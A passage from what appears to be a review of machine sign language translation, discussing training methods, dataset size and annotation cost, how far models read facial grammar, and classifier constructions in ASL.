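*SignDPO* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns a comparison much like the log margin into a training signal. It uses direct preference optimisation, which normally trains a model to prefer the better of two answers to the same question. *SignDPO* also keeps the answer the same and changes the input, raising the probability of the correct translation given the real signing relative to its probability given damaged signing. The damage includes swapping in another clip, setting all the landmarks to zero, removing the dominant hand, and reversing or shuffling the frames. Some of it affects the whole clip and some only the stretch around the frame that gets the most attention.

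On CSL-Daily, ordinary fine-tuning scored 21.8 BLEU-4. Using only preferences between good and bad sentences scored 25.1, and the full method scored 28.4. The 6.6-point gain overstates the method's value because the fine-tuning baseline was weak. Uni-Sign had already reached 26.4 on the same test without preference training. On How2Sign, the full method scored 15.58, compared with 15.50 for an earlier system, SSVP-SLT.

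Development and test data also leaked, because the team produced its bad sentences with a language model fine-tuned on its own system's outputs for those sets and the correct translations. This can't explain most of the gain, since the version without those sentences still scored 27.95.

Pu and colleagues report only BLEU and ROUGE, which don't show whether the method reduces guessing. A model could satisfy part of the training signal by lowering its probabilities when it detects a damaged input, and detecting the damage takes no knowledge of signing when every landmark is zero. The swapped clips are better training because they contain real signing, and only the content is wrong.

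Another approach steers the model's attention. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* found that after ordinary fine-tuning on signing, a general model wrote fluent English while attending to the background and the signer's clothes. A penalty for attention outside the hands and face raised BLEU-4 on How2Sign from 13.89 to 14.55. Reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap with the reference then raised it to 15.38, about half the total gain, and steering attention towards moments of strong movement added the last 0.16. *RVLF* (2025) also rewards whole sentences for overlap with the reference, so a lucky guess can earn the same reward as a correct reading.

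Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent Thoughts*, changed the decoder instead. Their model first condenses the video into eight ordered summaries. For each word, the decoder uses the summaries to determine what to express, then uses them to select the relevant part of the video. Replacing this two-step decoder with a simpler one lowered BLEU-4 on PHOENIX from 27.5 to 26.2. The evidence that the translations are more faithful is a handful of examples, such as a sentence about treating someone to KFC in which an older system left out the restaurant. The summaries are lists of numbers, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to check against the signing.

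It may also be possible to reduce guessing without retraining. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) describes a method for general models that answer questions about images. At each step, the method also runs the model on a different image and subtracts the result, on the theory that whatever the model would write for any image comes from the language prior. Applied to signing, the method would penalise the guessed "north" in the invented example, which had a probability of 0.45 with the wrong clip, and barely affect the "north" that the model had read. But weather forecasts have much in common. If the signers in both clips mention rain, the subtraction would also penalise "rain" as a correct translation.

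## How much of the failure is a shortage of data?

A model trained on few examples of signing paired with text has little to rely on except its language prior, so an obvious way to reduce guessing is to train on more video. Developers who did this got much better translations, but the gains shrink as the datasets grow, and some errors have persisted through every increase so far.

The table lists the main datasets for translation. BOBSL consists of BBC programmes with an interpreter signing in British Sign Language, and CSL-News consists of Chinese news broadcasts. Jiang and colleagues built LC-HKSLT from videos of Hong Kong government and Legislative Council briefings. Most of the figures come from the review by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues.

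| Dataset | Sign language | Hours | Signers | Sentences, captions or clips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX-2014T | German | 11 | 9 | 8,000 | TV weather forecasts |
| CSL-Daily | Chinese | 23 | 10 | 21,000 | Studio |
| How2Sign | American | 79 | 11 | 35,000 | Studio |
| BOBSL | British | 1,467 | 39 | 1.2 million | TV |
| CSL-News | Chinese | 1,985 | Not reported | 751,000 | TV news |
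| LC-HKSLT | Hong Kong | 1,311 | 14 | 432,000 | Official briefings on YouTube |
| YouTube-ASL | American | 984 | Over 2,500 | 610,000 | YouTube |
| YouTube-SL-25 (includes YouTube-ASL) | More than 25 | 3,207 | Over 3,000 | 2.2 million | YouTube |

Other language technology has far more training data. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of audio, more than 200 times the length of YouTube-SL-25. For text translation, *Scaling Sign Language Translation* (Zhang, Tanzer and Firat, 2024) reports a dataset with about 243 million sentence pairs for French and English alone. Even SL2T's 100,000 hours are about a seventh of Whisper's total.

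The hours are also spread unevenly. ASL accounts for 1,394 of the 3,207 hours in YouTube-SL-25. Only four other national sign languages (Indian, Polish, German and Brazilian) have more than 100 hours, and Danish Sign Language has one hour. Tanzer and Zhang found video in at least 55 sign languages, but they named the dataset after the 25 or so with at least 15 hours to avoid overstating its coverage. They call even 15 hours extremely low.

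### Why sign language data is scarce

Developers of text translation can collect documents that people have already written in two languages. Signers don't generally write their sign languages, so somebody has to film the signing and pair it with text. Each sign language also has a small community of users. Tanzer and Zhang searched YouTube for public videos that were tagged as related to any sign language and had captions uploaded by a person. They found 81,623 candidates, of which 39,197 were usable.

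Glossing sign language takes much longer than transcribing speech. *How2Sign* (2020) reports that ASL linguists needed an hour to gloss 90 seconds of video, or 40 hours per hour of signing. *RAIDAL* (2026) cites about 80 hours per hour for PHOENIX, based on an annotator with two months' experience who took four hours to gloss three weather forecasts of about a minute each. Transcribing English speech takes three to six hours per hour of audio, according to *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025).

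The same paper gives a figure of 30 to 120 hours for trained linguists to write down the sounds in one hour of audio from a spoken language with no established writing system. Glossing falls inside that range, which suggests that much of the work comes from the lack of a written form, and less from having to work with video. The two jobs are not equivalent, however, because a gloss line omits most of what the face and the signing space contribute, and a fuller record of signing would take longer.

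Annotators also have to agree on what to call each sign. For CSL-Daily, native signers and researchers first labelled each sign with a Chinese word of similar meaning and ended up with over 3,000 labels, many of them different names for the same sign. To find the duplicates, the team compared labels with similar meanings, then trained a recogniser on the data and checked the pairs of labels it confused most often. After three rounds of this, 2,000 labels remained (*Improving Sign Language Translation with Monolingual Data by Sign Back-Translation*, 2021).

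If glossing an hour of video takes 40 to 80 hours of work, glossing all of YouTube-ASL would take 39,000 to 79,000 hours. *Segment, Embed, and Align* (2025) reports paying deaf interpreters about $40 an hour for annotation, and at that rate the job would cost $1.6 million to $3.1 million. A large company could afford that, but few university teams could. Finding enough skilled annotators might be harder, since the work would occupy 22 to 44 of them full time for a year.

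Privacy limits what researchers can share. Jiang and colleagues plan to blur every face in the public version of LC-HKSLT, which protects the interpreters but also removes the grammar that signers express with their faces. Tanzer and Zhang release only a list of YouTube video identifiers, so a video disappears from the dataset when its owner deletes it, and two teams that download the dataset a year apart will not have quite the same data. *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 datasets, lists dead links and regional blocks among the drawbacks of YouTube-ASL.

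Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues say proper consent would require an explanation in the signer's own sign language, clear limits on reuse, a policy on whether anyone may build an avatar from the signer's likeness, and fair pay. Large datasets rarely meet this standard. *ASL STEM Wiki* (2024) presented its more than 300 hours of science articles, signed by 37 certified interpreters, as the largest dataset with signer consent, although BOBSL and YouTube-ASL already existed and were several times larger.

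### Whose signing is in the data?

Television and official briefings supply about 4,800 of the roughly 8,100 hours in the table, counting YouTube-ASL once. Most of that signing is probably interpreted from speech by people who have to keep up with the speaker. They condense what is said, and their signing may follow the spoken language more closely than deaf people's signing in conversation does.

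Another drawback of training on interpreted video is that the captions record what the speaker said, not what the interpreter signed. If the interpreter leaves out a place name, the caption still contains it, and enough examples like this would teach a model to guess words that it has no evidence for in the video.

The captions are often badly timed too. BOBSL's subtitles are timed to the audio, and the signing comes later. *A Tale of Two Languages* (2024) used BOBSL, where the clip for a subtitle lasts 3.4 seconds on average. If an interpreter were two seconds behind, about 60% of that clip would show the end of the previous sentence. The researchers therefore used subtitles that another program had shifted to match the signing. Tanzer and Zhang accepted captions that were off by up to a couple of seconds, and reduced the effect by training on 34-second stretches of video with the neighbouring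 captions as context. In LC-HKSLT the text can also be wrong, because Whisper transcribed the speech.

YouTube has more variety, but researchers can't check all of it. For YouTube-ASL, three native signers reviewed individual videos over several months. For YouTube-SL-25, Tanzer, a hearing, non-native signer, sampled videos channel by channel over a four-day weekend. A later check of 100 random videos found one that did not belong, one borderline case and three by learners whose translations were not really complete. Those error rates are low enough for training.

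The gaps in who appears in the videos are more serious. Automatic classifiers put only 60 hours of the dataset, or 1.9%, in the darker half of a ten-point skin-tone scale. The dataset also has very little video from Central and South America, Africa and much of Asia. This is partly because most of the Central and South American candidates were live events with a small interpreter in the corner and badly timed captions, and Tanzer rejected them.

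### What more data has improved

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough published test of scale. They collected captioned signing videos from YouTube without filtering them by hand, about 2,800 hours of ASL and about 6,600 hours in up to 80 sign languages including ASL. They trained nine language models, three sizes from each of three families, on pose landmarks from each set.

Training on all the languages instead of ASL alone raised the largest ByT5 model's BLEURT score on FLEURS-ASL from 41.7 to 52.7, and the smallest ByT5 model's score on How2Sign from 30.4 to 37.1. The team highlights these gains, but the full results are less consistent. On How2Sign, the extra languages raised the scores of five of the nine models and lowered the other four. Larger models were not reliably better either, and the smallest ByT5 model, with 582 million parameters, often beat the largest, with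 3.7 billion. The largest did better when the team trained the models to write in 42 languages at once, with an average score of 48.1 against 39.9 for the smallest.

Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned their models on six tests covering ASL, Greek Sign Language and three sign languages of Switzerland. The additional sign languages raised the ASL score on How2Sign only from 51.7 to 53.5, but doubled the Swiss French Sign Language score from 15.4 to 31.2. One of the two Swiss German tests did not improve.

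The team also raised the scores without adding any signing video. When they trained the ASL model further on a mix that included text translation between English and 11 other languages, its average over the six tests rose from 31.1 to 37.5. Adding machine-translated copies of the ASL captions in those 11 languages raised it to 40.9. The extra 3,800 hours of video in other sign languages, without the text, had raised it to 40.3. The text therefore helped about as much as thousands of hours of video. Some of the gain presumably came from writing better German, French and Italian, but that can't explain all of it, because the Greek score rose by eight points with the added text even though Greek was not among the 11 languages.

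Tanzer and Zhang had a similar result with YouTube-SL-25. They trained one model on only the ASL portion and another on the whole dataset. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the whole dataset scored 37.7 on Swiss German Sign Language and the ASL-only model scored 27.9, although only 18 of the 3,207 hours are Swiss German Sign Language. The German captions in the full dataset may explain the difference, because they gave the decoder, which came from a language model trained mainly on English, practice in writing German. The ASL results are clearer evidence that sign languages share something a model can learn, since both models write English when translating ASL. Training on the whole dataset raised the score on FLEURS-ASL from 33.7 to 40.1, but the score on How2Sign without fine-tuning stayed at about 30.

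The gains from more data also level off on How2Sign. According to the results collected in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, SSVP-SLT scored 39.3 BLEURT without extra ASL video, while three systems with different designs that also trained on YouTube-ASL scored between 49.4 and 50.4. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reached 51.7 with nearly three times as much ASL, and 55.7 when they added the other languages, the text and a larger model. Their model outscored all three systems, two of which date from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that at this level the amount of training data matters more than the design. Its best score was also within a point of the human translator's 56.6, yet Zhang and colleagues called the model "far from usable". Fine-tuning had adapted it to the subjects and recording conditions of How2Sign, so the score is little guide to how well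 it would translate other videos.

The scores on FLEURS-ASL without fine-tuning are a better guide, although each team tested on different clips.

| Model | Hours of signing in training | BLEURT | Interpreters in the test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzer and Zhang, ASL only | 1,394 | 33.7 | 3 |
| Tanzer and Zhang, all languages | 3,207 | 40.1 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ASL only | 2,800 | 41.7 | 1 |
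| Zhang and colleagues, all languages | 6,600 | 52.7 | 1 |
| SL2T | Over 100,000 | 70 | 5 |

Scores rose 11 points when the data grew from 2,800 hours to 6,600, and another 17 when it grew fifteenfold to 100,000. It is unclear how much of that 17 came from data, because Google DeepMind does not describe SL2T's size or its decoder, and language models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. The choice of interpreters in the test clips could also account for a few points, as the human translator's scores showed.

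Jiang and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied only the amount of data. Their system scored 21.2 BLEU-4 with a 30-hour subset of LC-HKSLT and 30.2 with all 1,311 hours. Most of the gain came from the first additions of data, after which scores levelled off. They made sure that no sentence appears in more than one part of the subset, but they don't describe doing this for the other 1,280 hours. Those hours come from the same kind of briefing, with the same few interpreters, and officials repeat themselves, so the gain may come partly from familiar phrases.

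### Which errors shrank?

Tanzer and Zhang published four translations by their 2024 model, chosen at random. "She is allergic to bee stings", in Swiss Italian Sign Language, became "She has a better bee". A book with a foreword called a preamble became a book with a "word shield". A sentence about a friend's fiancé who would soon join the army lost the fiancé and put the friend in the army instead. Only the ASL sentence, about a self-defence technique, kept roughly its original meaning. In the other three, the model recovered one or two content words but lost the relations between them.

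SL2T's published errors are much smaller, such as the wrong first letter in "prey", the missing claws and the present tense for a past event. The company chose these examples, all of them in ASL, so the contrast exaggerates the progress. Still, a gain of 17 points or more on the same benchmark is consistent with a real improvement from scattered words to nearly complete sentences, and more data very likely contributed to it.

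More data is most likely to reduce the remaining errors in rare signs and fingerspelling, because more hours of video contain more examples of both. More video can't fix tense errors in clips that lack context. Classifier constructions fall somewhere in between, because a larger dataset will contain more of them but seldom the same one twice.

### Labels made by machine

Researchers can also get more out of existing video by having a program label the signs. Momeni, Bull and colleagues (2022) did this in *Automatic dense annotation of large-vocabulary sign language videos*, starting from the subtitles of BOBSL. If a subtitle contains a word, the corresponding sign probably occurs nearby in the video, and a program can search for it. The team also searched for synonyms, corrected the subtitles' timing, and added a sign recogniser's confident predictions. This raised the number of confident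 labels from 670,000 to 5 million.

*A Tale of Two Languages* used such labels to train a recogniser for continuous signing. A model that recognises single signs moves along the video two frames at a time and labels what it detects, and a clean-up step removes unreliable labels. During training, the sign-level part of the error counts only the frames that still have a label, so unlabelled stretches do no harm, but they also add nothing to what the new model learns about individual signs.

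*Bootstrapping Sign Language Annotations with Sign Language Models*, by Lea, Baltatzis and colleagues at Apple, describes a program that labelled more than 300 hours of signing video. The program takes the video and its English text, runs one recogniser for fingerspelling and another for single signs, and uses a language model with a few worked examples to produce a ranked list of likely annotations. The labels cover glosses, fingerspelled words and classifiers, with start and end times. Even on clips that contain only one sign, the sign recogniser's first guess is right just 74% of the time. A professional interpreter annotated nearly 500 videos by hand to check the output.

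Machine labels are best for common dictionary signs, which the recogniser already knows, and worst for whatever it handles badly. None of these three projects labels the eyebrows. People can correct machine labels. In *Segment, Embed, and Align*, deaf experts did this for 14 episodes of a Swiss television programme, starting from signs a model had marked and glosses it had filled in. *RAIDAL* reduces the labelling work by selecting the clips likely to add most. Its recogniser reached a 45% error rate with 55 minutes of glossed video, compared with 69 minutes for clips chosen at random, which saves 9 to 18 hours of labour.

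### More captions or better labels?

The argument for scaling is that it has improved translation more than any other change. Thousands of hours of video already have captions, which cost almost nothing to collect, and gloss-free models can learn from them directly. Part of the benefit also transfers to sign languages with very little video of their own.

For most sign languages, though, there is little more video to collect, and transfer has not yet brought their scores near those for ASL. Zhang and colleagues' best score on Swiss French Sign Language was 41.1, compared with 55.7 on How2Sign, but the two tests are not equally difficult. Captions also give the meaning of a whole sentence without showing which movements expressed which parts. A model has to work out from many examples that raised eyebrows meant "if". It can't learn this from examples where the interpreter left out the condition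 or the caption belongs to the previous sentence.

Systems trained with glosses did well on far less video. Ni and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to the datasets' narrow subjects and to reliance on BLEU. The narrow subjects may well contribute, but BLEU is a poor explanation, because the gloss-trained SingleStream led on PHOENIX only in the question scores, not in BLEU.

Careful labels are probably most useful in small amounts, for what models learn poorly from captions. At the slower PHOENIX rate, glossing 100 hours of signing would take 8,000 hours of work and cost about $320,000. Also marking the eyebrows, the signing space and the classifiers might multiply that cost several times, but it would still be modest for any company building these systems. Developers could then train a model on those labels and test whether it still leaves out the claws. If it did, the cause would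 more likely be the model's input or design than a lack of examples.

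## Do models read the face and body as well as the hands?

Researchers can test whether a model has learned the grammar of the face and head, because face and head movements can change a sentence's meaning while the hands make the same signs. Sazonov, Gurbuz and Malaia (2026) explain in *Lost in Expression* that Saudi Sign Language has no hand sign to mark a yes/no question. The signer raises the eyebrows and tilts the head forward, and without those movements the same signs make a statement.

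The face also expresses degree. In Saudi Sign Language, furrowed brows, squinting eyes and a downturned mouth together mean something like "very" and can strengthen an adjective, a verb or a classifier construction. A flap of the tongue marks small size. In German Sign Language, a nod can put a sentence in the past (Pham and Avramidis, 2025, *The Importance of Facial Features in Vision-based Sign Language Recognition*). In ASL, the eyebrows show where a condition ends, as in the sentence about Maya and John.

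Some signs also look nearly the same on the hands but come with different facial expressions. *FEA-SLT* (Tu and Weng, 2026) shows this for the German signs SNOW and HOTTER. The gloss-free system SpaMo translated a forecast of snow on Saturday as one of hotter weather.

### One video, two sentences

An overall score can't show whether a model handles these distinctions, because a translation can go wrong in many other ways. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, by Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, introduces ASL Minimal Translation Pairs (ASL-MTP), a dataset of 1,275 ASL videos. Each video comes with a correct English translation and a wrong one that differs in one respect. For a video that asks "Are Jen and Joe married?", the wrong translation is "Jen and Joe are married." In other pairs the team changed a number, swapped a fingerspelled name,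 replaced "if" with "when", or added or removed "not". The videos come from a linguistic research collection with four signers, in which annotators had already marked when each facial marker occurs.

The researchers give the model the video and compute how unlikely each sentence is under the model, so it doesn't have to write a translation. Their measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each piece of text, averaged over the sentence. The model is right if the wrong sentence has the higher average, so guessing would score 50%.

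The team tested SHuBERT with the ByT5 decoder, the same components Nguyen Doan used. SHuBERT takes close-up images of the eyes and mouth, so the eyebrows are in its input. The researchers then greyed out parts of the signer and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of pairs the model got right.

| Correct sentence | Where ASL marks it | Pairs | Everything visible | Face covered | Hands covered | Only hands visible |
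|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right number | Hands | 119 | 87 | 77 | 61 | 75 |
| The right fingerspelled word | Hands | 170 | 78 | 72 | 49 | 68 |
| The right classifier meaning | Hands | 150 | 63 | 59 | 51 | 53 |
| The right question word | Hands, lowered brows | 123 | 75 | 76 | 66 | 72 |
| Negative | Hands, headshake | 104 | 80 | 77 | 69 | 71 |
| Positive | Hands | 104 | 65 | 66 | 34 | 53 |
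| "If" rather than "when" | Hands, raised brows | 155 | 70 | 70 | 56 | 72 |
| "If" rather than "when" | Raised brows only | 50 | 68 | 70 | 60 | 76 |
| Statement | No question marker | 150 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Yes/no question | Hands, raised brows | 57 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Yes/no question | Raised brows only | 93 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 10 |

The model depends heavily on the hands. With the hands covered, its accuracy on fingerspelling drops to chance. Covering the face also lowers accuracy by ten points on numbers and six on fingerspelling, although both are made with the hands. Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that signers were mouthing some of the words. This fits the drop in BLEU-4 that Ranum and colleagues found on PHOENIX when they masked the face. Models evidently get some information from the face, but it may be mostly mouthed words.

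### Why does the model turn questions into statements?

The model did worst on yes/no questions, assigning a higher probability to the statement for over 90% of them. It also chose the statement for 97% of the videos that were statements. Across all 300 pairs it was right about 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The model's preference for statements is strong enough to hide any weak effect the eyebrows might have, so the results don't quite show that it can't detect them. It did even worse on the 57 questions that also have a marker on the hands. With both the hands and the face covered, it still chose the statement about as often as before, so the preference comes from the decoder or the training data.

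With the hands covered, the model mostly favoured negative sentences whatever the signer did. It picked the negative sentence for 69% of the negative videos, but the positive sentence for only 34% of the positive videos. Looking at the first figure alone would suggest that the model made decent use of the headshake. The bias may be a side effect of averaging surprisal, because once a model has written "hasn", the rest of "hasn't" is nearly certain, which lowers the average.

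Averaging the two directions removes the bias. The model then scores 72.5% with everything visible, 71.5% with the face covered and 51.5% with the hands covered. But covering the face doesn't fully hide a headshake, since SHuBERT also gets the position of the nose as part of the body. With only the hands visible, the model scores 62%, so the head and body probably contribute something to negation.

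For the 50 conditionals that only the face marks, the model was right 68% of the time, and covering the face made no real difference, so it must have been using something else, such as the kind of event the signer describes. Accuracy rose to 76% with only the hands visible, but that is a difference of just four pairs out of 50. Mistakes on this test are also less serious than the error in the sentence about Maya and John, because "when" still links the two events, while that error drops the condition altogether.

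A greyed-out face is unlike anything in the training data, so it could disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the missing information. To check this, the team retrained SHuBERT without the face. Accuracy on yes/no questions stayed at 9% to 11%, and accuracy on numbers was about the same as with the face covered only during testing. But accuracy on question words fell from 75% to 54%, while accuracy on conditionals with a hand marker rose from 70% to 89%. Neither change appeared when the researchers covered the face only during testing. I would treat both changes as variation between training runs until someone replicates them.

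BLEURT scores would not have shown any of this. When the team had the model translate the same videos, its translations of questions marked only by the eyebrows scored 52, the second-highest of the eleven groups.

### A Saudi test with three splits

ASL-MTP covers one model and one sign language. Sazonov and colleagues examined a different model, Uni-Sign, on Isharah-1000, a Saudi Sign Language dataset. The dataset has 15,000 smartphone videos of 18 signers performing 1,000 sentences (*A Signer-Invariant Conformer and Multi-Scale Fusion Transformer for Continuous Sign Language Recognition*, 2025). The signers copied each sentence from a video prompt.

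The team fine-tuned a version of Uni-Sign trained on Chinese news for translation into Arabic and for recognition, which means writing out the glosses. They measured recognition by word error rate, the number of glosses one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, as a percentage of the number in the correct sequence, so a lower rate is better.

| Split | What the test contains | Translation, BLEU | Recognition, word error rate |
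|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Familiar signers and sentences | 81.56 | 17.78% |
| Signer-independent | Signers who are not in the training data | 52.19 | 49.56% |
| Unseen sentences | Sentences that are not in the training data | 2.13 | 90.74% |

The paper's main text gives 55.69 for translation with new signers, but either figure is well above the previous best of 42.5. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would probably think the model translates fairly well.

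The last row shows that it doesn't. When the team tested translation on new sentences, nearly everything the model wrote was a sentence from its training data, and none of its answers was completely correct. It had learned to pick the closest match from those sentences. This works on Isharah-1000 because each sequence of glosses has a single translation. A model can choose the right sentence from a few distinctive hand signs, so training does little to teach it what the eyebrows mean.

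Uni-Sign couldn't have learned that anyway. The tracker finds 133 points on the signer, and Uni-Sign keeps 69 of them: 42 on the hands, nine on the body and 18 on the face. The face points cover the jaw, lips and nose but not the eyebrows, so the input includes only the head tilt from the Saudi question marker. *SignFLIP*, a newer system, keeps the same number of points in each group.

Some of the signers also wear a niqab, a veil that covers everything but the eyes. The tracker often failed completely on them and put the face points where no face could be. It did better with hidden hands, and placed the fingers plausibly when a hand went behind a table. Sazonov and colleagues chose not to score veiled signers separately, arguing that a fluent signer understands people in veils and a good model should too. That is a reasonable goal, but separate scores would have shown how much of the error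 comes from tracking.

### Which points influenced the output?

To find out what the model relied on, the team used integrated gradients. The method compares the real input with a neutral baseline, here a pose in which every coordinate is zero. It moves from the baseline to the real pose in small steps, and at each step measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. The attribution of a coordinate is:

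(real value − baseline value) × average sensitivity along the way

Suppose the output is 3a + b², and both a and b go from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 10. The sensitivity to a is always 3, so a gets 2 × 3 = 6. The sensitivity to b is 2b, which averages 2, so b gets 2 × 2 = 4. Together they account for the whole rise of 10. Sazonov and colleagues added up the attributions for each part of the signer, with these results on the random split:

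| Part of the signer | Recognition | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 54.8% | 71.9% |
| Body | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| Face | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The face has the smallest share in both tasks, partly because of how the team grouped the points. The "body" includes five points on the head, for the eyes, ears and nose, which record the tilt of the head, a part of the grammar. Moving them to the face would raise the face's share to about 18% in recognition and 9% in translation.

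The face's share in translation was 5.8% with new signers, about twice its share in the other two splits. Sazonov and colleagues suggest that the model uses the face to identify who is signing. That seems doubtful, because the signers perform largely the same sentences, so knowing who is signing would reveal little about the sentence, and the model had never seen these signers before the test. The face's share showed no similar rise in recognition. On a poster about the study, Sazonov and colleagues write that all the evidence points to minimal use of facial signals, a stronger claim than these figures support.

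Attribution shows that an output depends on some part of the input, but not that the model uses it correctly. The mouth could receive the same share of attribution in a model that reads words from the lips and in one that recognizes a facial expression meaning "very". A small share can also be appropriate, since raised eyebrows may change only a question mark in the translation. Attribution also depends on the baseline. Comparing a face with a row of zeros measures the effect of having any face in the input. Measuring the effect of raised eyebrows would require a baseline of the same signer with a neutral face, and an input that includes eyebrows.

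### Does adding the face improve the scores?

Adding the face or head to the hands usually improves a model's performance by a modest amount. Sazonov and colleagues list six studies from 2008 to 2022 in which the improvement was roughly 1.5% to 13%. The gains can be much larger for signs that the hands barely distinguish. With hand landmarks alone, a model in *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) confused the Azerbaijani signs for TOURIST and TRAVEL 37% of the time. Adding the face cut this to 11%.

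Pham and Avramidis picked 12 common German signs at random, to avoid favouring the face, and trained two video models on close-ups of different regions. One model identified 80.5% of the signs correctly from the upper body alone, 88.2% with the mouth added, and 82.8% with the eyes added instead. The other scored 84.0% from the upper body and 86.4% with the mouth added, a gain within the margin of error. The mouth probably helped because half of the 12 signs use an extended index finger and signers mouth a different word with each. It isn't surprising that the eyes added little in a test of single signs, because much of the grammar expressed in the upper face applies to whole sentences.

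Tu and Weng tested whole sentences. They added a separate face component to a gloss-free translation system, using an image model already trained to recognise emotions in photographs. BLEU-4 rose by 1.62 points on PHOENIX and 1.46 on CSL-Daily. They then picked out 84 CSL-Daily sentences that express an emotion or ask a question, and checked that the signer's face visibly showed it. The gain on these sentences was 5.65 points. Without the face component, for example, the system translated "It is dark, I am afraid" as "Night is very quiet."

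This is good evidence that the face carries information the rest of the system was missing, but weaker evidence about grammar. Many of the questions contain a word such as "where" or "whose", which has its own hand sign. The emotion model may also confuse emotion with grammar, and Tu and Weng acknowledge that they don't separate the two. They trained each version only once.

In two studies, adding face points lowered accuracy. In *Neural Sign Language Translation based on Human Keypoint Estimation*, a 2018 study of Korean Sign Language, adding them to the hands and body lowered BLEU from 65.8 to 65.3, and adding them to the hands alone lowered it from 62.9 to 59.9. The researchers suspected that the 70 face points were outweighing the others. Johnny, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used only 19 face points in *AutoSign*, but the word error rate on Isharah-1000 still rose from 10.1% to 13.7%.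 They attribute the increase to differences between signers' faces. The tracking failures on veiled signers could also explain it, because a model may do better with no face points than with wrong ones.

The evidence is clearer for the body. In the same experiments by Johnny and colleagues, adding body points to the hand points cut the error rate from 16.3% to 10.1%, probably because the body points help show where the hands are.

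### Where does the information get lost?

A model could ignore the face because of poor tracking, missing input points, weak training or undemanding tests, and the evidence differs for each.

Tracking is a problem for systems that use landmarks. O'Brien, Sant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation*, compared eight trackers, none designed for signing, by training the same translation model on the output of each. The two best reached about 11.5 BLEU on PHOENIX, compared with about 10 for MediaPipe, the tracker that SL2T uses. One of the two, Sapiens, records 243 points on the face. But the trackers also differ in how well they follow the hands, so the comparison doesn't show how much translation would improve with better face tracking alone.

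Input selection fully explains why Uni-Sign can't use the eyebrows, and it would be easy to fix. But neither tracking nor input selection can explain the results on ASL-MTP, because SHuBERT gets actual images of the eyes and eyebrows, and the full model is still biased toward statements. Nguyen Doan correctly warns that dropping the face risks losing the difference between a statement and a question, but keeping the face in the input isn't enough to preserve that difference.

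That leaves training as the most likely cause for SHuBERT. A yes/no question and the matching statement contain nearly the same English words, so training penalizes a model only slightly for translating the question as a statement. If statements are also much more common in the captions, a model that always expects a statement will usually be right. The image features may also contribute. SHuBERT uses DINOv2 to describe the face, and when Tu and Weng tried DINOv2 in their own system, the system scored 25.2 BLEU-4 on PHOENIX, compared with 26.4 with a model trained on emotions. The difference is small and comes from single training runs, but it suggests that a general image model may not capture expressions well.

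The tests give developers little reason to fix these failures. Tu and Weng note that researchers normally strip the punctuation from PHOENIX translations before scoring them, so a missing question mark doesn't lower the score. On CSL-Daily, where the punctuation stays, they compared the sequence of punctuation marks in 116 translations with those in the references. Adding facial input raised the match from 64.9 to 68.6 out of 100.

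ASL-MTP is a much better test, but it can't separate the effect of the eyebrows from the model's bias toward statements, because it keeps the video fixed and changes the English. Researchers could instead film a signer making the same signs with and without raised eyebrows, and compare the probability the model gives the question each time. The English would be identical, so the bias toward statements would cancel out. Users of SL2T can't see its probabilities, but they could run a rougher test by signing both versions to the phone and checking whether a question mark appears.

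## What happens to classifier constructions and the use of space?

Raised eyebrows look much the same from one question to the next, so a model could learn them from enough examples. Classifier constructions are harder to learn this way because signers compose them for the occasion and seldom repeat one exactly. The locations that signers set up in the signing space also change with every conversation. To interpret either, a model has to use the movement itself and what the signer said earlier.

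### One truck on a winding road

Suppose an ASL signer telling a story about a trip signs TRUCK and CABIN and holds the left hand at shoulder height to show where the cabin is. The right hand takes ASL's vehicle handshape, with the thumb, index finger and middle finger extended and the thumb on top. It starts low, weaves from side to side as it slowly rises, and stops just short of the left hand. In English, this would be "The truck crept up the winding road and stopped just below the cabin." Three sentences later, the signer points to the same spot and signs SLEEP, meaning that everyone slept at the cabin.

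| What the signer does | What the translation must recover | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the vehicle handshape | The vehicle is the truck | The sign TRUCK, earlier on |
| Raises the hand as it moves | The road goes uphill | The hand's height over time |
| Weaves from side to side | The road winds | The shape of the path |
| Moves slowly | The truck creeps | The speed |
| Stops short of the left hand | The truck stops just below the cabin | The distance between the hands |
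| Points to the cabin's spot | Everyone slept at the cabin | A position from three sentences earlier |

A dictionary could list the handshape, which identifies the truck only as some kind of vehicle, but not the movements. If a model distinguished five shapes of path, three slopes, three speeds and three ways of stopping, this one handshape would have 135 meanings, without counting the position of the other hand. Handshapes also differ between sign languages. The example in the review by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues is a flat hand that stands for a vehicle.

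The same movement can also have different meanings. In the sentence about Maya and John, the weaving hand showed careless driving, but here it shows the bends in the road. A viewer can tell which is meant from the signer's face and the rest of the story. Before choosing between such meanings, a model has to determine whether a movement is just part of a dictionary sign or adds a meaning of its own.

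A system that missed most of these details could still write "The truck drove up to the cabin." Few readers would notice that the bends were missing. Such omissions would matter more in a story about an accident, if the question was whether the truck stopped before or after a crossing.

### How much signing is outside the dictionary?

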